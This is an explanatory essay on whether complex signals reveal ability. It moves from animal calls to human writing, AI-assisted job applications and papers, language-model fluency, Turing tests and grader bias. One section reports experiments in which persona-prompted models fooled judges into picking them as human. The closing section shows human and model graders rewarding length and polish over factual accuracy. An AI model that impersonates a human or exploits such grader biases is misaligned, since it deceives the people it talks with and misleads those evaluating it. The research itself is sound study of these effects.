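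This explanation fits bees and apes, but it is hard to test because only humans evolved language, and the evidence about early human societies is indirect. Beecher acknowledges that other animals may lack some cognitive ability that nobody has identified yet. If monkeys also have poor control over their calls, conflict of interest may only partly explain why their signals are simple, but general intelligence would not be the limit in either case.

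### Information or influence?

Biologists also dispute whether animal signals carry information at all. Owren and colleagues consider this idea a misleading metaphor borrowed from human language. They define signalling as the use of specialised behaviour or body features to influence another individual. An alarm call with an abrupt start may work by startling the listener, and a frog's chuck may work by stimulating a sensitive part of the female's ear. They argue that it does not help in either case to suppose that the sender encodes a message and the receiver decodes it. They add that the receiver need not benefit from responding.

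Seyfarth and colleagues defend the concept of information, which they define as a reduction in the receiver's uncertainty. If a signal gave receivers no useful information on average, natural selection should favour receivers that ignored it, and senders would eventually gain nothing by producing it. They also argue that the sound of a call alone cannot explain why vervets respond differently on the ground and in a tree, or why Diana monkeys treat two very different sounds as related.

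The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Owren and colleagues accept that a listener can learn from a reliable correlation between a call and a predator, which is all that Shannon's theory requires. Seyfarth and colleagues accept that some sounds are arousing or unpleasant in themselves. Beecher regards the two views as perspectives on the same process, and considers influence the more useful concept where the interests of signaller and listener conflict, and information the more useful one where they coincide. Explaining the evidence from monkeys seems to require listeners that learn and remember, but this does not mean that every part of a signal evolved to inform them.

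The dispute affects how to interpret bits. If Owren and colleagues are right, the entropy of a thrasher's song may mostly measure how well it holds a listener's attention, rather than how many messages it contains. Researchers could still calculate the mutual information between a call and an event, which requires only a correlation. In Seyfarth and colleagues' view, the figure also depends on the listener, as it does with the bee's dance. They report that chickens respond differently to a food call if they already know food is present.

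## Does complex writing show ability in people, and does it still when AI helps to write?

Employers, universities and journal editors use writing to judge the person who wrote it, and they have some reason to. People with large vocabularies tend to be more intelligent. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) traces this finding to a 1904 paper by the psychologist Charles Spearman. It also cites a 1999 study by Pennebaker and King, in which students who used a higher percentage of long words in class assignments had better exam grades and higher scores on the SAT, a US college admission test.

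More detailed evidence comes from British children born in a single week of 1958. At age 11, they each wrote about 250 words on the theme "Imagine you are 25". Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education*, used 10,511 of these essays to predict the children's scores on cognitive ability tests. A language model converted each essay into 1,536 numbers that capture its wording and meaning. Wolfram added several hundred other measures, such as readability, variety of vocabulary, and spelling and grammar error rates, and trained statistical models on all of them.

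Wolfram then tested the predictions on children whose scores had played no part in the training. The measure of accuracy was

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared errors from always guessing the average)

A value of 0 means that the essays don't help to predict scores, and 1 means that they predict every score perfectly. For general cognitive ability, in the 3,399 children with all the necessary data, the value was 0.57 for the essays, 0.62 for detailed assessments by the children's teachers, and only 0.15 for genetic data. On an IQ scale, which has a standard deviation of 15 points, always guessing the average would typically be wrong by 15 points, and a prediction from the essay by 15 × √(1 − 0.57), or about 10. That is impressive for 250 words by an 11-year-old, but an error of 10 points is still large for any one child.

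Tests of general ability usually include verbal questions, so writing should predict scores on them to some extent. The essays also predicted non-verbal ability, though less well, at 0.37.

The accuracy may not be due to complexity, because almost all of it came from the language model's numbers, which reflect what a child wrote about as well as how. Adding the traditional measures of vocabulary, readability and errors helped only slightly. Variety of vocabulary did carry some information, since the number of different words, adjusted for length, was among the predictors in nearly 97% of the models. Family background may also explain part of the link between writing and ability. Wolfram cites a study of 60,000 applicants to the University of California, whose admission essays predicted 49% of the variation in their SAT scores but also 16% of the variation in household income.

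### Reasoning without language

Language and reasoning can be different abilities despite a strong correlation across thousands of children. Strokes and other brain damage can cause aphasia, the loss of the ability to produce or understand language. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews cases of people with severe aphasia who can still solve mathematical problems, reason about causes and work out what another person believes. In such experiments, for example, people with aphasia who see the numbers 123 and 321 can recognise that the same pattern leads from 456 to 654 (The New York Times, 2024).

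Brain scans of healthy people support the same conclusion. A network of areas in the left hemisphere responds when people speak, listen, read or write. It responds little when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer code, which engage other areas.

People can also have strong language skills when their reasoning is impaired. Some people with brain damage struggle to solve problems but appear to have full command of their language, and people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, can have an intellectual disability and close to typical language. Fedorenko and colleagues note that others have made a related argument about language models.

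They acknowledge that brain damage sometimes harms both abilities, and they attribute this to the areas being close together. Deaf children who grow up with little or no access to language also show delays in some kinds of reasoning, but they can still learn mathematics and build a rich knowledge of the world.

Some linguists reject the wider claim that language is mainly for communication. Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, argues that language creates thoughts, primarily for communicating with oneself, and Noam Chomsky also disagrees with Fedorenko and colleagues. Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain has such a distinct language network, because they think ordinary language use draws on regions throughout the brain. These disputes are serious, but they matter less for judging people by their words, because someone who can do algebra but cannot put a sentence together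 is more capable than their speech suggests, whichever side is right.

The aphasia cases are compatible with Wolfram's results. People with long arms tend to have long legs because the same genes and nutrition affect both. Similarly, good health, schooling and upbringing may improve both writing and reasoning in most people. Aphasia can impair language without impairing reasoning. According to MIT's *Separating logic and language*, people with aphasia can still play chess or manage the family's finances, but others often mistake their difficulty in communicating for difficulty in thinking.

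### Long words, human readers and automated graders

Many writers try to look more intelligent by using longer words. When Oppenheimer polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4% admitted they had used complicated language in an essay to make it sound more valid or intelligent.

To test whether this works, Oppenheimer took excerpts from six application essays for graduate study in English and replaced either a third or all of the nouns, verbs and adjectives with their longest synonyms in a thesaurus. Each of 71 students read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the writer and rated their confidence in that decision, which gave a score from −7 to 7. The original excerpts averaged 0.67, those with a third of the words replaced averaged −0.17, and those with all of them replaced averaged −2.1.

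Automatic word replacement can make any text clumsy, so Oppenheimer tested the reverse by replacing the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with shorter ones. Readers' ratings of the author's intelligence rose from 4.26 to 4.80 out of 7. Even students who knew they were reading Descartes rated him as more intelligent when they read a simple translation (6.5) than when they read a more complex one (5.6).

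Oppenheimer's explanation is that readers rate an author lower when the text takes effort to read. In a fourth experiment, printing an essay in a hard-to-read font lowered the author's rating from 4.50 to 4.04. When the text was hard to read because the printer was obviously low on toner, readers seemed to overcompensate, and rated the author at 5.0 instead of 4.0.

The evidence for the penalty on long words is weaker than it looks. Oppenheimer reports the first four experiments as statistically significant, but on the usual two-sided test their p-values are about 0.09, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.10. All four results point the same way, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The participants were all Stanford students, and Oppenheimer notes that experts might react differently to the jargon of their own field.

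These results do not contradict the finding that students who use long words get better grades. Students who know many long words may well be more able on average, but taking them from a thesaurus just makes an essay harder to read. Human readers seem at least partly able to avoid mistaking words used this way for a sign of ability.

E-rater, an automated essay grader from the US testing organisation Educational Testing Service, measures features such as the length and rarity of words, the number of paragraphs and the rate of grammatical errors. It then combines them using the weights that best reproduce human graders' scores on earlier essays. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) compares this to judging how well read someone is by the books on their shelves, which usually works but fails when someone buys books without reading them.

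In 2014, Perelman and three students wrote the BABEL Generator, a program that turns one to three keywords into grammatical-looking nonsense. One of its essays contained the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." On a practice version of the GRE, a US graduate admission test, the scoring program e-rater gave that essay 6 out of 6. It gave the same mark to 15 of the other 37 essays Perelman submitted. Fourteen of the 16 top-scoring essays were between 950 and 999 words, so length probably helped a great deal.

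Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), two of whom worked at ETS, confirmed the problem on a much larger scale in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. They generated 106,239 essays with Perelman's program, and the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. They also built a detector that separated nonsense from genuine essays without error in 41,260 test cases. Among 434,656 real exam essays, it flagged only 90, nearly all of which human graders had given the lowest mark or judged impossible to score. In important exams, human graders are a further safeguard, because ETS typically discards e-rater's score if it is far from theirs.

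Perelman replies that no student could run the generator in an exam, and that the detector would miss students who memorise rare words and pad their essays. An earlier ETS experiment suggests that a few rare words would not help them much. Replacing up to 5% of the words in real essays with longer, rarer synonyms left 80 to 90% of the scores unchanged. But Perelman points out that 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words.

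### When a polished letter carries information

Long words are a poor sign of ability when they take the writer no effort. Costly signalling theory explains why. A signal can be reliable if it is worth sending for those who have the quality it signals, but not for those who lack it. The economist Michael Spence developed the theory in 1973 to explain how job applicants can use education, for instance, to show an ability that employers cannot see directly. The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a similar idea for animals in the same decade, and Alan Grafen later worked out a mathematical version.

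Suppose that half of all job applicants are able writers. A polished letter takes an able writer 2 hours and anyone else 8, and every applicant would work up to 5 hours for the better chance of a job it brings, so only able writers send one. An employer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether an applicant is able. Seeing whether the applicant sent a polished letter removes all of it, so the signal carries 1 bit of information.

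If AI can write an equally polished letter for anyone in half an hour, everyone gains the equivalent of 4.5 hours of work by sending one. Everyone therefore sends one, and the letter gives no information about the sender's ability.

| Time needed for a polished letter | Gain to able writers | Gain to others | Who sends one | Information about ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours for able writers, 8 for others | 3 | −3 | Able writers only | 1 bit |
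| 1 hour for able writers, 4 for others | 4 | 1 | Everyone | 0 bits |
| Half an hour for everyone | 4.5 | 4.5 | Everyone | 0 bits |

In the middle row, AI has only halved the time, and the others still need four times as long as able writers. But a letter is now worth writing for both groups, so it no longer distinguishes them. Employers could expect a more elaborate letter that takes able writers 2 hours and others 8 even with AI, and the letter would again carry 1 bit. Higher standards would not help if, as in the bottom row, AI made every letter equally quick for everyone to write.

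The signal can also lose information gradually. If half of the less able applicants use AI and the rest send no polished letter, three-quarters of all applicants send one, and two-thirds of those are able. The signal then carries about 0.31 bits. An employer learns a little from a polished letter and can still conclude from its absence that the applicant is not an able writer.

### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

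Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this theory on Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the site added its own AI writing tool in April 2023.

A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well the writer had tailored them to the job. Proposals almost identical to another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. The measure of effort was the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application. The average before ChatGPT was only about a minute and a half, but workers who spent longer tended to write better-tailored proposals. This was also true across applications by the same worker.

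| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for the proposal | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 2.96 | 4.63 |
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $26 | $15 |
| Change in a hired worker's chance of finishing with a five-star rating, per extra point | +1.7 percentage points | About 0 |

Before ChatGPT, employers preferred workers with better-tailored proposals, and those workers did better on the job if hired. By 2024, the preference was much weaker, and tailoring scores no longer predicted success. The later sample of completed jobs was smaller, but chance still could not easily explain the change.

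Effort still predicted success almost as well as before, but it no longer showed in the text. Proposals from the site's AI tool averaged 11.88 points, and those that workers spent longer on scored lower. A worker could get a highly tailored proposal with one click, and those who edited it may have made it plainer.

The proposals' scores varied more in 2024 than before, so employers could still see differences between them, but they could learn less about the workers from those differences. The same distinction exists between entropy and mutual information in animal calls.

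Employers also seem to have valued tailoring rather than general polish. Before ChatGPT, they showed no clear willingness to pay for good English, a professional tone or a list of relevant skills. A worker could send the same polished proposal to a hundred employers, but tailoring took effort each time.

Other conditions also changed between the two periods. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, for example, so employers may have read each one less carefully. But Galdin and Silbert found a similar decline when they looked only at applications that the employer had probably considered. The timing is also consistent with AI causing the decline, since tailoring began to lose its effect on hiring after ChatGPT's release and lost more after the site introduced its tool.

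To estimate the effect on who gets the jobs, they built a mathematical model of the market before ChatGPT and removed written signals from it. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These simulated changes depend on estimates of ability inferred from workers' prices and effort, and on the assumption that proposals carry no information. Real employers in 2024 still gave some weight to tailoring.

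### Scientific papers with and without AI help

In science, complex writing has become a bad sign among papers written with AI. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed more than 260,000 manuscripts that researchers had posted online since 2023, in fields from physics to law. They identified those written with AI help by comparing the words in each abstract with the words typical of abstracts from before ChatGPT and of a language model's rewrites of those older abstracts.

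They measured complexity with the Flesch reading ease score, which in its standard form is

reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

On the Flesch Reading Ease scale, a lower score means more complex text. Text with 20 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word scores about 51. Replacing words with longer synonyms until the average reaches 1.9 syllables lowers the score to about 26 without adding any ideas.

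As a rough measure of quality, the team checked whether each paper had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to have appeared in one if they showed no signs of AI help, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The AI-assisted papers also had more complex writing on average. The pattern was similar when the team measured syllables per word, certain grammatical constructions or promotional language.

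Publication takes time and depends on much besides quality, so the researchers also examined expert reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference, including rejected ones. More complex writing again went with higher scores among papers written without AI help, but with lower scores among those written with it.

AI makes complex writing easy, which explains why complexity would stop being a good sign but not why it would become a bad one. Perhaps authors with strong results edit the AI's prose until it expresses exactly what they mean, while authors with less to report leave it as it is. That would match the job applications, where AI-written proposals that took less time scored higher. The detection method may exaggerate the pattern, because it probably counts papers with heavily edited AI prose as written without AI. Reviewers may also mark down research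 because they dislike prose that sounds like AI.

Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show cause and effect. Their data and Galdin and Silbert's both end in mid-2024, and AI systems have since become far more capable. If AI improves the research as well as the prose, complex writing in an AI-assisted paper might no longer be a bad sign.

Judging researchers by their prose also put those who write in a second language at a disadvantage. After authors began using AI, they posted between 36 and 60% more papers than similar authors who did not, depending on the archive. The increase was as high as 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. Some of them probably had good research that was slow to write up in English, so their prose would have made them seem less able than they were. AI may make prose a less useful sign of these authors' ability, but it may also keep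 them from being underrated.

Writing was linked to ability in people because writing well took knowledge and effort. An 11-year-old in 1969 could not easily write an essay far beyond her own vocabulary and ideas, and a freelancer in 2021 had to read the job description before writing about it. With a language model, a child or freelancer could now submit the same text without that knowledge or effort.

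## How far does fluent text show what a language model can do?

Even if a polished letter no longer reveals much about its sender, it might reveal something about the model that wrote it. Fluent text is grammatical and sounds natural, whether or not it is true or useful. Producing it takes some ability, but the history of language models shows that it takes much less than most readers would guess.

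### Why fluency comes first

Language models learn to write by predicting text that people have written. Developers split a huge collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The penalty for each prediction is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to that token.

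Reasoning can improve these predictions. *TinyStories* (Eldan and Li, 2023) gives the example of a girl who wants a cat or a dog and whose mother refuses the dog. Suppose a model has learned that both animals are common in such stories, but cannot work out which one is left. It gives each a probability of one half, so the penalty is 1 bit. A model that can rule out the dog avoids nearly all of that penalty. But if only one word in 50 depends on reasoning like this, learning to reason saves an average of 0.02 bits per word. Grammar helps to predict almost every word, so a model gains far more from learning grammar first.

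Eldan and Li tested how small a model could be and still write coherent English. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old would understand, then trained very small models on those stories. GPT-4 graded the small models' attempts to finish about 50 stories. In the table, width is how many numbers a model uses to represent each token. All four small models have 12 layers.

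| Model | Grammar (out of 10) | Consistency with the story so far | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 64 | 6.19 | 4.75 | 4.84 |
| Width 128 | 7.25 | 7.20 | 6.02 |
| Width 256 | 7.80 | 8.38 | 6.66 |
| Width 768 | 8.30 | 9.20 | 7.00 |
| GPT-4 | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

The narrowest model scored 71% as high as GPT-4 for grammar but only 48% as high for consistency. Grammar marks also levelled off earlier in training than the other two marks. The marks are only a rough guide, since GPT-4 was grading imitations of stories it had helped to write, and models that grade text can be biased towards particular styles.

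In one story that language models were asked to complete, Lily likes cats and dogs, but her mother won't let her have a dog. The models had to say what she asked for instead. A model with 2.5 million parameters continued with "her mom if she could have a dog", and one with 33 million wrote "her dad for a cat". Both are good English, but only the second makes sense. GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and much broader training, had Lily ask her father and receive a Chihuahua. The small models could write fluently partly because the stories described such a limited world.

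### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is getting the form of language right, such as knowing that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, or that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are" even though the nearest noun is singular. Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which also requires reasoning, knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. The paper bases this distinction on evidence from brain scans and aphasia that language and reasoning are separate in humans.

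They warn against assuming that anything good at language must be good at thinking, and against dismissing a system as a poor model of language because it reasons badly.

Fluency used to be a good way to tell language models apart. Mahowald and colleagues compare how several systems continued the phrase "The meaning of life is". An early neural network added "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction", then produced completely ungrammatical text. GPT-2, from 2019, wrote grammatical sentences that didn't clearly make sense, such as "Everything about being with people is tied to those characteristics." GPT-3 and GPT-4 both gave grammatical, coherent answers, so grammar does little to help rank them, though it does separate the early network from GPT-2.

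Even formal competence can be hard to test. One team asked models whether sentences were grammatical and concluded that the models could not tell good sentences from bad. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) re-examined the data with established methods in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* and found that the models captured human judgments well. They point out that someone can produce well-formed sentences without being able to state the rules.

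In the 2024 version of their paper, Mahowald and colleagues judged that models were close to human level in formal competence in English but patchy in functional competence. The judgment about functional competence is now out of date for formal reasoning. Developers have since trained models directly on problems with checkable answers, and AI has solved major open problems in mathematics. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. But mathematics is only one part of functional competence, and these proofs are much weaker evidence of how well models understand people or everyday situations.

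Suppose a text is equally likely to come from a weak language model or a strong one, and both write fluently 99 times in 100. If a reader finds the text fluent, the odds are still even, so fluency provides 0 bits of information about the model's ability. The fact that a tiny model can write fluently without reasoning is therefore no reason to think that a fluent frontier model probably cannot reason.

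### ELIZA and GPT-4o in the Turing test

Conversation might seem a better test than a single text, because the judge can ask questions. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran Turing tests with 284 people, some of them students and the rest recruited online. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes. One of the machines was ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

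Some of the language models received only brief instructions to convince the judge that they were human. Others also received a persona prompt, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human. Random guessing would give about 50%.

| System | Without persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
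| ELIZA | 23% | Not applicable |
| GPT-4o | 21% | Not tested |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% |

GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a program about 60 years older, although GPT-4o could write essays and computer code and ELIZA could do neither. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports a similar result from a simpler version of the test run online, in which ELIZA scored 22% and GPT-3.5 scored 20%.

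The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score without improving the model's reasoning. It mainly changed the style, making the writing plainer. The prompt in an earlier experiment, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), asked for very concise replies, slang and occasional spelling errors.

In the 2025 study, the judges' most common reasons for their decisions were linguistic style (27%) and the flow of the conversation (23%). They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. One judge, with 87% confidence, picked ELIZA over a real person, explaining, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile."

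Judges were more often right when they identified a witness as human because it didn't know something an AI would know. A capable machine can therefore fail this test by showing what it can do. A machine may still need intelligence to pass long and probing questioning, but these conversations did not test that, because they had a median of eight messages and were mostly small talk.

The results are still some evidence of ability. Keeping up a character while answering a stranger's questions takes skill, and ELIZA could not adopt a persona because its rules were fixed. Jones and Bergen chose GPT-4.5 and LLaMa because these models had done best among seven language models in a trial run. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing, which is narrower than general intelligence.

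### AI text compared with human text

Researchers have also looked for signs of ability in the statistics of AI text, but Zipf's law doesn't provide one. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared answers by people and by ChatGPT to the same questions. Among the 2,000 most common words, the Zipf exponent was 1.02 for people and 1.01 for ChatGPT. Among rarer words, it was 1.70 for people and 1.79 for ChatGPT, which means that word frequency fell slightly faster with rank in ChatGPT's answers.

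Much weaker systems also produce text with statistical patterns similar to those in human writing. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) reports that the vocabulary in text from an older kind of neural network grew along the same sort of curve as in human writing, only slightly faster. *Random Text, Zipf's Law, Critical Length, and Implications for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models inherit such regularities from their training text. Even random typing comes close to Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its frequency rank, so following the law is little evidence of what a model can do.

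A large vocabulary can be a sign of a weaker model. In *Heaps' Law in GPT-Neo Large Language Model Emulated Corpora* (2023), models imitating medical abstracts used more distinct words than human authors did, largely because of words that appeared only once. The more advanced models in the same family came closer to the human pattern.

Grammar distinguishes AI text from human text. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, gave six models roughly the first 500 words of thousands of human texts, from academic articles to television scripts, and asked for 500 more in the same style. They compared the results with how the originals continued. GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as people did (for example, "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows"). It also used about twice as many nouns made from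 verbs or adjectives, such as "development", and used "tapestry" 155 times as often.

These differences had little to do with how capable the models were. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters wrote much like the version with 8 billion, though the larger one does better on other tests. When Reinhart and colleagues trained a program to identify the author of each text, most of its mistakes came from confusing larger and smaller versions of the same model. Nieth and Gracheva (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, also found that size did not determine which of seven models wrote most like people, and that the closest model varied with the kind of text.

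The type of training mattered more. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, used grammatical features at close to human rates. Instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to answer questions and follow requests, differed much more from people. A dense, noun-heavy style may therefore reflect a model's further training rather than its ability.

AI text can also be both varied and repetitive. Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, compared 8 million words of human writing with 8 million from various models. The human texts contained about 123,000 different words and the AI texts about 46,000. The phrase "one of the most" appeared 870 times in the human texts and 2,787 times in the AI texts. The AI texts came from a limited set of prompts, which may account for some of the repetition.

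Yet individual AI texts often have a wider vocabulary than human ones. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) tested 18 recent models on emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat. Every model used more varied wording than the human comparison texts in all four categories, although some of the human texts were very short, which may have affected the result. But when models repeated the same task, they often began with the same five words. A model's wording can therefore be varied within each text and still be repetitive across many texts.

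### Did text become more complex as models improved?

The two most direct comparisons of model generations had different results. For *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026), Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues had models write opening paragraphs for New York Times headlines. They compared models from 2023 with a newer group that included GPT-4o, using entropy to measure how varied the grammar was. The newer models used a narrower range of sentence structures and grammatical word types.

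The newer models' sentences were longer, however, averaging about 26 to 30 tokens, compared with 18 to 19 for the older models and 22 for the newspaper. Despite their length, a program that analyses grammar processed them faster, taking 4.6 seconds for an average GPT-4o sentence and 12.2 for one from the 2025 newspaper articles. The older models were all base models and the newer ones were all instruction-tuned, so the study cannot separate the effect of greater capability from that of a different kind of training.

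Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, gave 240 people and four OpenAI models the same essay question. They counted the different words in every stretch of 50, treating forms such as "walk" and "walked" as one word, and found a rise in lexical diversity.

| Writer | Different words per 50 |
|---|---|
| People, high school to doctorate | 38.3 to 38.7 |
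| GPT-3.5 | 41.3 |
| GPT-4 | 41.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 45.0 |

This shows that the apparent trend depends on what researchers count. It does not directly contradict Gude and colleagues, who counted the grammatical roles of words instead of the words themselves. The human results are also a reason not to read too much into word variety. People with doctorates scored no higher than people who had only finished high school, and GPT-3.5 scored higher than either. The question was general and the writers received a flat fee, so a harder task might have revealed differences between them.

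Changes in capability have been far larger. The research organisation Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version.

No study seems to have tracked the complexity of AI text over those 14 months, and the 2026 comparison of 18 models covers only one point in time. But word variety could not have risen nearly as much as performance did, because a stretch of 50 words can contain at most 50 different ones, and o4-mini had already reached 45 in 2025. Judging models by their vocabulary could therefore have shown little of the improvement.

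### Predicting text and producing it

There is one measurement based on text that does follow capability closely. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because storing a token takes about −log₂ p bits, the same as the penalty in training. Adding up these bits over a long text and dividing by its length gives

bits per character = −Σ log₂ p(token) / number of characters

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, calculated this for 31 public models from different developers. They used web pages, code and mathematics papers recent enough that the models were unlikely to have trained on them. They then compared the results with the models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Models that needed fewer bits had higher scores, with a correlation of about −0.95, and differences in compression accounted for about 90%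 of the variation in scores.

This link is much stronger than any found between birdsong and problem-solving, and it supports the old idea that prediction requires understanding. For example, following a proof helps in predicting its next line. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) also reports that models whose internal representations came closer to the theoretical optimum for compression did better on six benchmarks.

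However, Huang and colleagues measured how well models predicted text written by people, not how complex the models' own writing was. Three imaginary systems show how much these two quantities can differ. Each system writes by drawing characters from its own predictions, and the figure for English is Shannon's rough estimate of 1 bit per letter.

| System | Entropy of its own text, per character | Bits per character to store English |
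|---|---|---|
| Treats 26 letters and a space as equally likely | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Always predicts the letter A | 0 | Infinite |
| Predicts English as well as possible | About 1 | About 1 |

The best predictor writes text that is more complex than a string of As but far less complex than random typing. As a base model gets better at predicting human writing, the entropy of its own text should approach that of human writing and stay there, rather than keep rising with ability. This fits the finding that base models use grammar at close to human rates. A strong model may even answer in one word, and it would still be able to predict a mathematics paper as well as if it had written a page.

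The compression measure also has limits. Huang and colleagues concentrated on base models, because further training to answer questions makes a model less suitable for compressing ordinary text, but most people use models that have had that training. Many systems now also work as agents, which can use tools and complete tasks in several steps. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) points out that earlier studies measured only the bare model, and tries to extend the approach to the whole system. The original measure also requires the probabilities that a model assigned to text it didn't write, which a person reading the model's answers never sees.

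## Do those who grade AI answers reward sophistication over correctness?

People often compare language models by reading two answers to the same request and choosing the better one, because many requests, such as those for advice on coping with stress, have no answer key. A language model that grades other models' answers, called a model judge, can also make the choice. Either grader may not know the right answer, so length, layout or a confident tone can sway the choice.

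### How choices become ratings

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, in *Chatbot Arena*, describe a website that ranks models by public vote. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site had gathered over 240,000 votes when the paper came out. Researchers often turn such votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

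expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A win counts as 1 and a tie as a half. If model A has 1,100 points and model B has 1,000, A's expected score is 0.64. After each comparison, A's rating changes by a fixed number, often 32, times its actual score minus its expected score. With 32, A gains 11.5 points if it wins and loses 20.5 if B wins. The rating reflects how often graders chose a model's answers, regardless of why they chose them.

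Collecting enough human votes on a new model can take weeks, so developers also use models as judges. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a test with 805 fixed requests. For each request, a version of GPT-4 compares the new model's answer with a baseline model's and estimates the probability that the new model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the new model's win rate.

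### Copying ChatGPT's style

In 2023, several teams trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these imitation models nearly matched it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models of up to 13 billion parameters. About 70 crowdworkers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

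However, the imitation models did no better on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving than they had before being trained to imitate ChatGPT, and sometimes did worse. They had picked up its style. When asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, the best imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, as ChatGPT did, but its answer was completely wrong.

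The crowdworkers' ratings still had some basis. Before the imitation training, the models often failed to follow instructions at all, so staying on task was a real improvement. Ratings also rose when Gudibande and colleagues started from a larger and more capable model, but hardly rose when they added more imitation data. Imitation worked better when it was narrower, and training on about 6,000 factual questions with ChatGPT's answers greatly improved accuracy on similar questions.

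### What an error costs

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, measured how much graders penalize different faults. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions, and revised them by hand where necessary. The versions varied in their factual and language errors and in length, at about 50 or 100 words. The graders were 377 crowdworkers, 20 experts with at least a master's degree, and two model judges, GPT-4 and an early version of Claude. The table shows how many Elo points each change lowered an answer's rating, compared with a correct answer of about 100 words.

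| Change to the answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the length | 121 | 133 | 386 | 268 |
| About three minor factual errors | 59 | 138 | 276 | 138 |
| About three major factual errors | 66 | 270 | 621 | 341 |
| Grammatical mistakes, but correct facts | 76 | 54 | 711 | 416 |

Human graders often declared ties, which kept their ratings close together, so the figures are best compared within a column. Among crowdworkers, halving an answer's length lowered its rating nearly twice as much as adding major errors, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day to relieve stress. The experts penalised major errors most, but they graded only 200 pairs, so their ratings are rough. Both model judges penalised major errors heavily but bad grammar even more, so a correct answer written by someone still learning English would usually have lost to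 a fluent one with major errors.

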